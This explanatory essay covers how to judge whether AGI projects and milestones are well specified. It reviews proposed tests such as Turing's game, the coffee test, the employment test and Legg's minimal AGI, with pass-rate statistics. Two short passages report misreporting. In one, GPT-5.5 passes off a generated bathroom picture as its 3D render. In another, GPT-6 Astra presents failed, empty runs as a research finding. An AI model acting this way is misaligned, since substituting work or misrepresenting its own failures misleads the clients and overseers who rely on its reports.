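# Judging whether AGI projects are well specified, and what counts as a testable milestone for general intelligence

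## What does it mean for an AGI project to be well specified?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform, or learn to perform, about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as people can. Researchers dispute the exact threshold. People have announced projects to build such a system since the 1950s, often without saying what result would count as success or how they planned to achieve it. A project is well specified when outsiders can check whether it has reached its target and its plan is detailed enough for a critic to find a mistake in it.

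### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which discusses future arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can work in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious.

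The term spread from a separate coinage. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The editors had also considered "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the makers of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers have minds.

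The editors wanted a contrast with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel gave chess, medical diagnosis and theorem proving as examples. They wrote that general intelligence had been the field's original aim, and that most researchers had given it up because it was so hard. They also doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time would produce a general system, since the best way to build one ability alone is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole mind.

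A narrow system can still be highly capable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems separately by breadth and performance. It puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in the narrow column at the highest level, above all humans. It puts ChatGPT, as of 2023, in the general column at the lowest level above "no AI".

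A company that promises only "AGI" has not yet specified what it will deliver, because the term still has no settled definition. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the book that gave the field its name, Goertzel and Pennachin conceded that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term". They loosely described it as belonging to systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve ones they did not know about when they were built. Morris and colleagues later compared nine definitions and found gaps in most. Defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do leaves open which tasks and which people. OpenAI's charter instead refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which may leave out abilities that have no clear price and seems to require that somebody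 first put the system to work.

### The target and the plan

A project's *target* is the result its researchers say it will produce. Its *plan* is the series of steps they expect to lead to the target, with reasons to think that each step will work. A *milestone* is an observable result, final or intermediate, that people use to judge progress. An *operational definition* defines a concept by the procedure for detecting or measuring it.

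The last of these comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) relates, philosophers came to reject this as a theory of meaning. One reason is that if the test is the concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the test is a good one. Psychologists kept a milder version, using operational definitions as provisional tools and leaving open the question of construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

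A company can usefully define its target as a certain score on a certain exam, because outsiders can then check the score. They can still deny that the exam has much to do with general intelligence.

A project can have a checkable target and still lack a workable plan for reaching it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer is valid. They noted that such a problem could be solved by trying every possible answer in order, but dismissed this method as inefficient. Anyone can check a safe's combination by pulling the handle, for example, but trying all ten billion ten-digit combinations at one a second would take more than 300 years. Herbert Simon drew the same distinction in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), where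 a definite criterion for testing solutions is one mark of a well-structured problem, and a space in which to represent the start and the goal is another.

Targets and plans can therefore be good or bad independently of each other, as ordinary engineering shows.

| | Realistic plan | Unrealistic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable target | A road bridge that must carry a 40-ton truck by next October. The engineers use a standard design and drive loaded trucks over it before it opens. | A machine that lights a 100-watt bulb for a year with no fuel and no outside power. Anyone can see whether the bulb is lit, but the plan violates the conservation of energy. |
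| Vague target | A "modern, welcoming" train station. The builders know how to do every part of the job, and at the end people can argue for years about whether it worked. | A "car that understands its driver". The inventor means to keep adding sensors until understanding appears. |

The bulb example needs particular care. A precise test only makes failure easy to see, but because it looks professional, a sponsor may take it as a sign that the inventor knows how to pass it.

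Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated AGI research like work on a perpetual motion machine. They replied that physical law strongly implies such a machine is impossible, while nothing in known science rules out AGI, which makes it "merely an engineering problem", if a very difficult one. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks AGI is impossible, but it does not help in judging a particular plan, because many designs that break no law of physics still do not work. They partly admitted this when, after giving their own system, Novamente, an "excellent chance", they remarked that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy".

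Being well specified is a weaker requirement than being realistic. If the inventor of the bulb machine publishes full drawings, the project is well specified but still hopeless, and an engineer can point to the bearing where the machine will lose its energy. If the inventor keeps the drawings secret, the engineer can still reject the machine because it violates conservation of energy. Critics of AGI projects have no such law to rely on, so they have very little basis for judging a project whose steps they cannot see.

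### Five questions for any project

1. What result would count as success?
2. Who could check it?
3. What result would count as failure?
4. Which intermediate results does the plan predict?
5. Why should the steps work?

Success, checking and failure concern the target. The predictions and the reasons concern the plan.

Research funders have asked for much of this for decades. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asks eight questions about every proposed program, known as the *Heilmeier Catechism* after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. Applicants must state their objectives without jargon, explain what is new in their approach and why they think it will succeed, say how much it will cost and how long it will take, and name the mid-term and final "exams". The catechism has no question about who grades the exams. That may matter little for a radar or an engine, since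 the agency can test the device, but it matters more when a company owns the system, picks the test and announces the score. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions that a system cannot have seen in training, and an independent third party to audit the questions and the results.

Asking what would count as failure is useful even when success has been defined, because people often define success in a way that leaves a wide middle ground, where the result is called "promising" and the project continues.

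### An invented announcement, before and after

Imagine that a company called Larkfield puts out this statement at the end of 2026:

> We are building the first truly general artificial mind. Our brain-inspired architecture combines memory, perception and reasoning in a single system. Early results are very encouraging, and we expect to reach human-level intelligence within five years.

Larkfield's statement doesn't define success. "Human-level" could mean winning at chess, passing a law exam or running a hospital ward. Nobody outside the company could check the claim, because Larkfield has the system and would choose the demonstration. The statement doesn't define failure either, so at the end of 2031 Larkfield could say that an early form of the mind already exists, or that it needs two more years. Larkfield could have called almost any result "very encouraging", so the phrase is not a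 prediction. The brain does have memory, perception and reasoning, but the statement gives no reason to think that joining three such parts produces generality. Pennachin and Goertzel, who favored combining methods, warned that simply plugging together modules from different kinds of AI does not work. An outsider would want to know how Larkfield's parts share information.

A repaired version is longer and less exciting:

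> By December 31, 2031, one system will complete at least 80 of 100 office jobs, each of which would take a qualified person up to a week. An outside institute will choose the jobs from twenty occupations, keep them secret until the test, run the test once and publish the score. Judges who do not know who did the work will decide whether each job is as good as a typical professional's. If the system completes fewer than 80, we will have failed. We expect it to complete 20 by the end of 2028 and 50 by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, it should learn an unfamiliar accounting program from its manual and still use it correctly a month later, with no retraining by our staff. Our design depends on this ability. A smaller version remembers such procedures for three days, and the period has grown each time we enlarged its memory. We do not know whether it will keep growing, and we will abandon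 the design if it stops.

Every score now either passes or fails. The words "run the test once" also matter. A system that can do 75% of such jobs would still score 80 or more on about one test in seven, through luck in which jobs were chosen. If it took five tests with fresh jobs each time and the company reported only the best score, it would pass more often than not.

The plan may well be wrong. For example, memory might stop improving at a week. But a critic can make that objection now, and everyone will know whether it is right by the end of 2027, four years before the deadline. The reasons for the plan are weak (one trend, from a small system), but people can examine them.

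Larkfield has also given up breadth by testing office jobs, which are a small part of what people can do with their minds. A skeptic may accept a score of 85 and still deny that the system is generally intelligent. The two sides would then disagree about construct validity, meaning whether the test measures general intelligence, but they could still agree about what happened in the test. Larkfield could drop the word "general" without changing its target.

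### When the specification can wait

A researcher can start work before answering all five questions. Even Bridgman said that his approach left theoretical physicists free to explore. He asked only that some part of the theory eventually connect to measurement. The philosopher Carl Hempel went further and argued that scientists often have to change how they measure a concept as their theories improve, so concepts and theories must develop together. A researcher who fixes the test for "understanding" on the first day may spend years getting better at the wrong thing. In the abstract of *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon called the boundary between well and ill structured problems "vague, fluid". He held that it depends partly on the problem solver's power. If so, a question can start out ill structured and become less so as people learn about it.

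The 2007 book's editors mostly presented it as open-ended research, which is fine for a collection of research papers. They counted the definition of general intelligence among the open research questions, said that no chapter offered a complete solution, and reported serious estimates of the time remaining until AGI that ranged from five years to centuries.

A project needs to be better specified when it takes outside funding, because someone other than the team now bears the loss. A small exploratory grant may need only a budget and a review date. A funder who pays for a large program in stages needs to know what the team should have achieved by each stage, because otherwise the only evidence of progress will be the team's enthusiasm.

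A prediction with a deadline can be checked only if it specifies what will happen by then. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1968 anyone could see that they were wrong. "AGI by 2030" can't be checked in the same way because it gives a year without specifying an event.

A claim to have achieved AGI most needs a definition set in advance, because otherwise the claimant can choose one that fits the result. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on September 3, 2026. As George Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, and by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties. More testing of Astra will not settle whether AGI has arrived until the people arguing about it agree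 on a test.

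## Which tests have been proposed to show that general intelligence has arrived?

The proposer of an *end-state test* would take a pass as proof that a machine has general intelligence, not just that it has come closer. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser compared four of these tests in *What is AGI?*, an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Andrew Ng, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have each proposed another since then.

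Anyone who proposes such a test assumes that no narrow system could pass it, and people have been wrong about this before. Muehlhauser cited the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence. Machines overtook the best human players about twenty years later, but those machines could do little except play chess.

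### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Turing thought passing required generality because the interrogator could bring up "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He argued that if people can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

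Turing suggested five minutes as the length of the imitation game but left open who the interrogators should be and how much they should know. Critics have since called the game too easy, because human judges are fallible, and too hard, because the machine has to lie while the person only has to be honest.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. The interrogator talked to a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

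The researchers gave two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, either a short or a long set of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The long set added the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who is interested in internet culture, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4o with the short instructions and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The figures below show how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

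| System | All games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would score about 50%, but so would any machine if the interrogators were guessing at random. The experiment included ELIZA to check for this, and ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so it passed Turing's test as most people interpret it.

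The results are much weaker evidence of general intelligence. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the difference came from the persona's instructions about slang, personality and short replies. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human.

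Jones and Bergen reply that a model can't win through superficial tricks alone, since to win a game it has to seem more human than a real person. They also consider it part of a model's flexibility that a prompt can easily change its behavior. These are fair answers to the charge of cheating, but Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly. Turing expected interrogators to use their freedom to ask about anything, but most of these interrogators made small talk about each other's day.

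### Longer games with harder judges

From 1990 the businessman Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that passed a stricter version of the Turing test. According to Muehlhauser, the program would have had to fool half the judges during a 30-minute conversation and also interpret sound and pictures. The organizers planned to settle the exact conditions only after a program had won a $25,000 silver prize. None had won it by the last contest, in 2019, so nobody ever attempted the $100,000 test. Programs competed for smaller prizes each year. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complains in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that imitating human typing errors may have helped them more than showing intelligence did.

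The strictest published rules come from a bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor says none will. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of typed conversation. At the end each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

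- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the three people.

This target is well specified by the standards of the field, but Kurzweil and Kapor didn't fix how many trials the computer has to win. A test session must include at least three such trials. If the computer were so good that the judges ranked the four candidates at random, it would meet the ranking condition in about 56% of trials. It would pass a three-trial session about 92% of the time if one win were enough, and about 18% of the time if it had to win all three. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground has to settle the required number of wins before the final session, preferably before anyone sees a transcript.

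Kurzweil has held himself to the stricter standard. He didn't accept the announcement by the organizers of a 2014 contest that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, and he expected a long period of dubious claims. Nobody appears to have held a session under the wager's rules yet. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Matthew Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses these rules, and its community forecast was 85% in October 2025.

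A two-hour Turing test would be harder to pass with slang and five-word answers. The extra time would not address the objections of critics who reject the format itself. Cohen (2005) reports in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that these critics find the test too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world.

### Making coffee in a stranger's house

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in their 2012 roadmap for AGI research. To pass, a robot must go into an average American house, find the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do, find the coffee and make coffee with it. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* describes the test as an example of competence with tools and sets it in "any randomly-chosen home".

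The random choice of home is the important part of the test, because a robot that makes coffee in its developers' own kitchen might be replaying a fixed set of movements. In a stranger's kitchen, the coffee may be in an unlabeled jar behind the rice. But the test covers only one chore. Muehlhauser drew a warning from self-driving cars, which he might have taken as a sign of AGI had he been working in the 1960s. Google got its cars to work with what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in advance. A company with enough money could similarly train a robot on tens of thousands of kitchens, and the robot might make excellent coffee but be unable to change a bed.

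Goertzel and colleagues also didn't say how many houses the robot must visit, how long it may take, or whether it can ask the owner where the filters are. One success in one house would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

No published trial appears to have tested a robot's ability to make coffee in randomly chosen homes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of self-driving cars, and a stranger's kitchen is highly unstructured.

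### Taking a university degree

Goertzel also suggested that AGI will exist when a robot can enroll in a human university, take classes the way people do and get a degree. Muehlhauser thought this was probably harder than making coffee. A student has to learn several subjects over several years from lectures, books and other people, so the test covers learning as well as existing knowledge. The university's existing examiners and degree rules would determine whether the robot passes.

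Universities designed those rules for people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human tests can mislead when machines take them, because the tests were designed to distinguish between people. An examiner who passes a student in contract law can assume that the student can read an apartment lease, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the second, but the examiner can't assume this about a machine. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same point in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* about the SAT and the bar exam, which don't distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn flexibly.

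Goertzel's condition that the robot take classes "in the same way as humans" answers part of this objection, because a chemistry student has to handle glassware and a drama student has to act with others. But much depends on the choice of degree. A language model could do most of the work for an online history degree without a body, and it is unclear from Goertzel's definition whether that would count. No robot is known to have earned a degree on his terms.

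### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's test with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He gave examples in lecture slides, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. He thought human-level AI should be able to do many of the things people can do, and jobs are a ready-made list of those things. The test also lets people measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do.

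Nilsson later added that the machines only need the *ability* to automate a job. Otherwise the result would depend on wages, laws and whether the job still existed. To make the test more exact, Muehlhauser suggested a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial truck license. He favored the employment test over the other three in his survey, though he doubted any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He argued that a talented person with a lifetime to train for each skill might pass nearly all of them, and that an AGI with a near-perfect memory could train much faster.

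Good evidence now exists on the remote-work part of this test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

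The best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects. A client would probably have sent back the other 202. How long a job takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for models. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at tasks a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

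The evaluators also built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about older models. But its estimate of GPT-5.5's automation rate was 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture from an image generator in place of a render of its 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this substitution.

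A score of 100% on the index would still not answer Nilsson's question. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Unlike a freelancer who is given a brief and some files, an employee often has to work out what the brief should have been.

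The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The researchers count this as failure because they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

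They had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks once models can do them holds down the average score, which matters when comparing scores over time. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

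AI has partly met the employment test. It can do some paid work as well as the professionals hired for it, but nobody has measured the fraction of whole jobs it can do, which is what Nilsson wanted to measure. His list also includes housekeeping cleaners, who work in the same kind of unpredictable rooms as the coffee robot.

### Learning a job that the judge has kept secret

Ng published his "Turing-AGI Test" at the start of 2026 because he thought companies were claiming to be close to AGI by lowering the standard for it. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The subject might train as a call-center operator, then take calls while receiving feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

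Ng argues that his test measures generality because the tasks are secret. When developers know a test set, they tune their models to it, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. It is much harder to prepare for a judge who can choose any work that can be done on a computer. The test also includes learning on the job, which most exams leave out.

But each judge picks only one job. If the judge chooses call-center work, a system could pass that would have failed at bookkeeping. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and one week in one job is a small sample of that. He could fix this by requiring passes from, say, thirty judges who choose independently. This would take more time and people, since each judge needs several days and a skilled person for comparison.

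Ng suggested a competition, but no results from one have appeared. The nearest evidence comes from shorter tasks. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Ethan Mollick (2026) applied a similar standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asking whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this standard but still falls well behind people in important areas. He also noted that the standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many.

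### Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. The 1911 cutoff is supposed to ensure that the system can't recall the theory, because no text from that time contains it. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's.

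Outsiders could check the answer with a calculation, which is unusual for a test of creativity. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory, general relativity, gives about twice that. It also accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers already knew about but couldn't explain. It would be remarkable for a system to derive both the larger bending and Mercury's drift from one set of equations.

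It would be harder to make sure that the system had done it alone. Einstein's 1911 paper already contained one of the theory's central ideas, that within a small region nobody can tell gravity from acceleration, so a system whose training data ran through December of that year would get a bigger head start than one whose data stopped in January. A single later textbook in the data would spoil the result. The people running the test would also know the answer, and they could steer the system toward it just by asking it to reconsider the geometry of space. A failure might only show that the system had too little training data, since today's large models train on far more text than anyone has digitized from before 1911.

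Passing would also be little evidence of breadth, since a system could be brilliant at physics and bad at planning a convention. A failure would not count against a claim of ordinary human-level intelligence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed this test, and Einstein himself needed four more years and a friend's help with the mathematics.

No one has published a full run of the test. OpenAI says its Astra model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is evidence of discovery. But mathematicians had already stated those problems, whereas Einstein had to decide that gravity was a problem about geometry.

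### Searching for months for something the system can't do

Of the three newer proposals, the one from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has the lowest threshold and the most demanding testing. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. Legg uses "full AGI" for exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, so Hassabis's 1911 test applies only to full AGI.

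In Legg's procedure, the system first has to pass a broad suite of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for a weak point, with full access to every detail of the system. If they find none, the system has reached minimal AGI.

The search addresses a weakness of fixed test sets. A model can do extremely well on a benchmark (Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games) and still have gaps that the benchmark doesn't test. People who look for those gaps and can see inside the system are more likely to find them than a fixed exam is to reveal them.

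However, this test depends on what counts as "typical." If a team finds that the system can't follow a conversation between four people at a noisy table, someone has to decide whether most humans can. The searchers also need a stopping rule, because months of hostile examination would reveal weaknesses in any person, such as misjudging probabilities or forgetting what they read an hour ago. A fair version would compare the system's failures with those of ordinary people on the same tasks. It would also fix the number of searchers and months in advance, because a small team with a short deadline might find no weaknesses.

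Legg thought minimal AGI was still in the future when he described the test. Nobody has published the kind of search he described. Epoch's staff found many weaknesses in the best models with far less effort than such a search would take, although planning research isn't something most people typically do.

### Which tests have machines passed?

Many people would fail several of these tests. Most adults have no university degree, and nobody could do every job on a long list. Hardly anyone could have found general relativity. Even in the imitation game, interrogators picked the real person only 27% of the time when the other player was GPT-4.5 with a persona.

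A defender of the test can reply that passing is meant to be *sufficient* for general intelligence, not necessary. That is reasonable, but if a generally intelligent being can fail the test, a machine may have general intelligence for years before it passes, and the date it passes won't show when AGI arrived.

| Test | Status in late 2026 | Would most people pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, five minutes | **Passed** in 2025, by GPT-4.5 with a persona | By definition about half the time against an equal; much less often against GPT-4.5 |
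| Loebner's $100,000 test | **Never run as written**; no program won the silver prize that had to come first | Probably |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | **Never run as written**; the deadline is the end of 2029 | Probably, though chance plays a large part in any one trial |
| Coffee test | **Never run as written** | Yes, except those who can't see or handle the equipment |
| Robot college student | **Never run as written** | No |
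| Employment test | **Partly met**; the best agent matched professionals on 15.8% of freelance projects in July 2026 | No, if one person has to do all the jobs |
| Turing-AGI test | **Never run as written** | Only in work they are skilled at or can learn in days |
| General relativity from 1911 | **Never run as written** | No |
| Minimal AGI | **Never run as written**; testers easily find weak points in current models | Yes on the typical tasks; no if any weakness at all counts |

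## What must a milestone state before outsiders can check it?

Nobody has run most of these tests as written, and some leave out too much detail to be run. The coffee test illustrates these gaps with a task everyone understands. Suppose a company sends its robot to ten strangers' homes and it makes coffee in nine of them. The company says the robot passed, and a critic says it failed. Both can defend their verdicts from the same results unless they agreed on the eight points below before the first visit.

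| Point to settle | What each side can say if it stays open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Company: it made coffee. Critic: all ten homes had the same drip machine. | Any coffee maker the household uses, starting from beans or grounds |
| Prior knowledge and help | Company: people have seen kitchens before too. Critic: your engineers had photographed these ones. | Any training beforehand, but no information about the test homes and no remote operator |
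| Time and cost | Company: the last cup took three hours, but it was coffee. Critic: nobody would wait that long. | 20 minutes per home and at most $50 of computing |
| Human comparison group | Company: it beat the teenagers we tried. Critic: any barista would beat it. | Adults who make coffee every week, sent to homes they don't know; suppose they succeed in 90% |
| Pass mark | Company: nine out of ten is excellent. Critic: a machine should manage all ten. | A success rate above the people's 90%, shown with 95% confidence |
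| Number of trials | Company: we stopped while it was doing well. Critic: do ten more. | 29 homes drawn at random, in a single series |
| Judge | Company: our engineer drank it. Critic: it was full of grounds. | Three outside tasters who don't know whether a robot or a person made the cup |
| Deadline | Company: we never said this year. Critic: you have had long enough. | December 31, 2028 |

The details in the last column are invented. Others would work as well if both sides agreed to them beforehand, but agreeing afterwards is much harder. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that early AI researchers had no shared definition of intelligence, so researchers in each program tended to judge progress by their own standards, and the meaning of "intelligence" shifted as machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard.

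Prior knowledge and help are especially easy to overlook when the system is software. A language model takes a test inside a *harness*, the surrounding software that sets its memory, its tools and the form of its inputs. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra got its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, and only 62.7% with the test organizers' harness. If OpenAI had promised "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without specifying the harness, it could have claimed success, and critics could have cited the 62.7% to dispute the claim.

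Precise milestones are also harder for non-specialists to understand. Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, wanted a benchmark that someone with a high school diploma could understand, partly because journalists and funders would otherwise garble it. "Make coffee in a stranger's house" meets that standard, but the table above doesn't. Researchers can keep the slogan for the public as long as they use the table to settle any dispute.

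### How many homes are enough?

If a robot succeeds in nine out of ten homes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, at 95% confidence. In tests of ten homes each, a robot that works in only 56% of homes would still succeed in at least nine about once in every 40 tests, and one that works in 99.7% of homes would fail at least once about as often.

To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 90%, the robot needs to succeed in 29 homes in a row. A robot that works in exactly 90% of homes would have a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of doing this. Its chance of succeeding in 28 in a row is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit.

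This test would also fail many good robots. A robot that works in 95% of homes would get through all 29 without a failure only 23% of the time. The testers could instead visit 46 homes and allow one failure, which would give the same protection against a weak robot passing by luck. The 95% robot would then pass 32% of the time, and a 99% robot would pass 92% of the time instead of 75%.

The company also has to commit to a single series of trials. If a robot with a 90% success rate keeps visiting homes until it gets 29 successes in a row, it will get there after about 200 homes on average, and a video of the last 29 will show no failures. The arithmetic also assumes that the company chooses homes at random. Testing 29 kitchens in one new apartment building, all with the same machine on the same counter, is closer to running one trial than 29.

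### Being right once and being right every time

Repeated trials are much easier to run with software than with robots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the names or layout.

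The researchers collected six answers from each model to every question. From these they estimated how often the model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen right answers out of sixteen. Small lapses lower this score sharply. A model that gets a question right five times in six scores 83% on it by the usual measure, but its chance of four right answers is one in three, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of its six answers avoid the mistake.

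| Model | Right on a single try | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly on all six tries. Six of the 18 models would pass a milestone of "95% on questions that are easy for people" if one try counts, but none would if the model has to be right every time. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

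The comparison with people is less clear. Four people answered each original question once and were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. No person made all sixteen tries. If a person's mistakes were independent at that rate, only about one person in five would get all sixteen right. They probably aren't independent, so the real share may be much higher, but a milestone that demands perfect consistency from machines should measure it in people as well. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so models would probably do better on easy questions that weren't selected this way.

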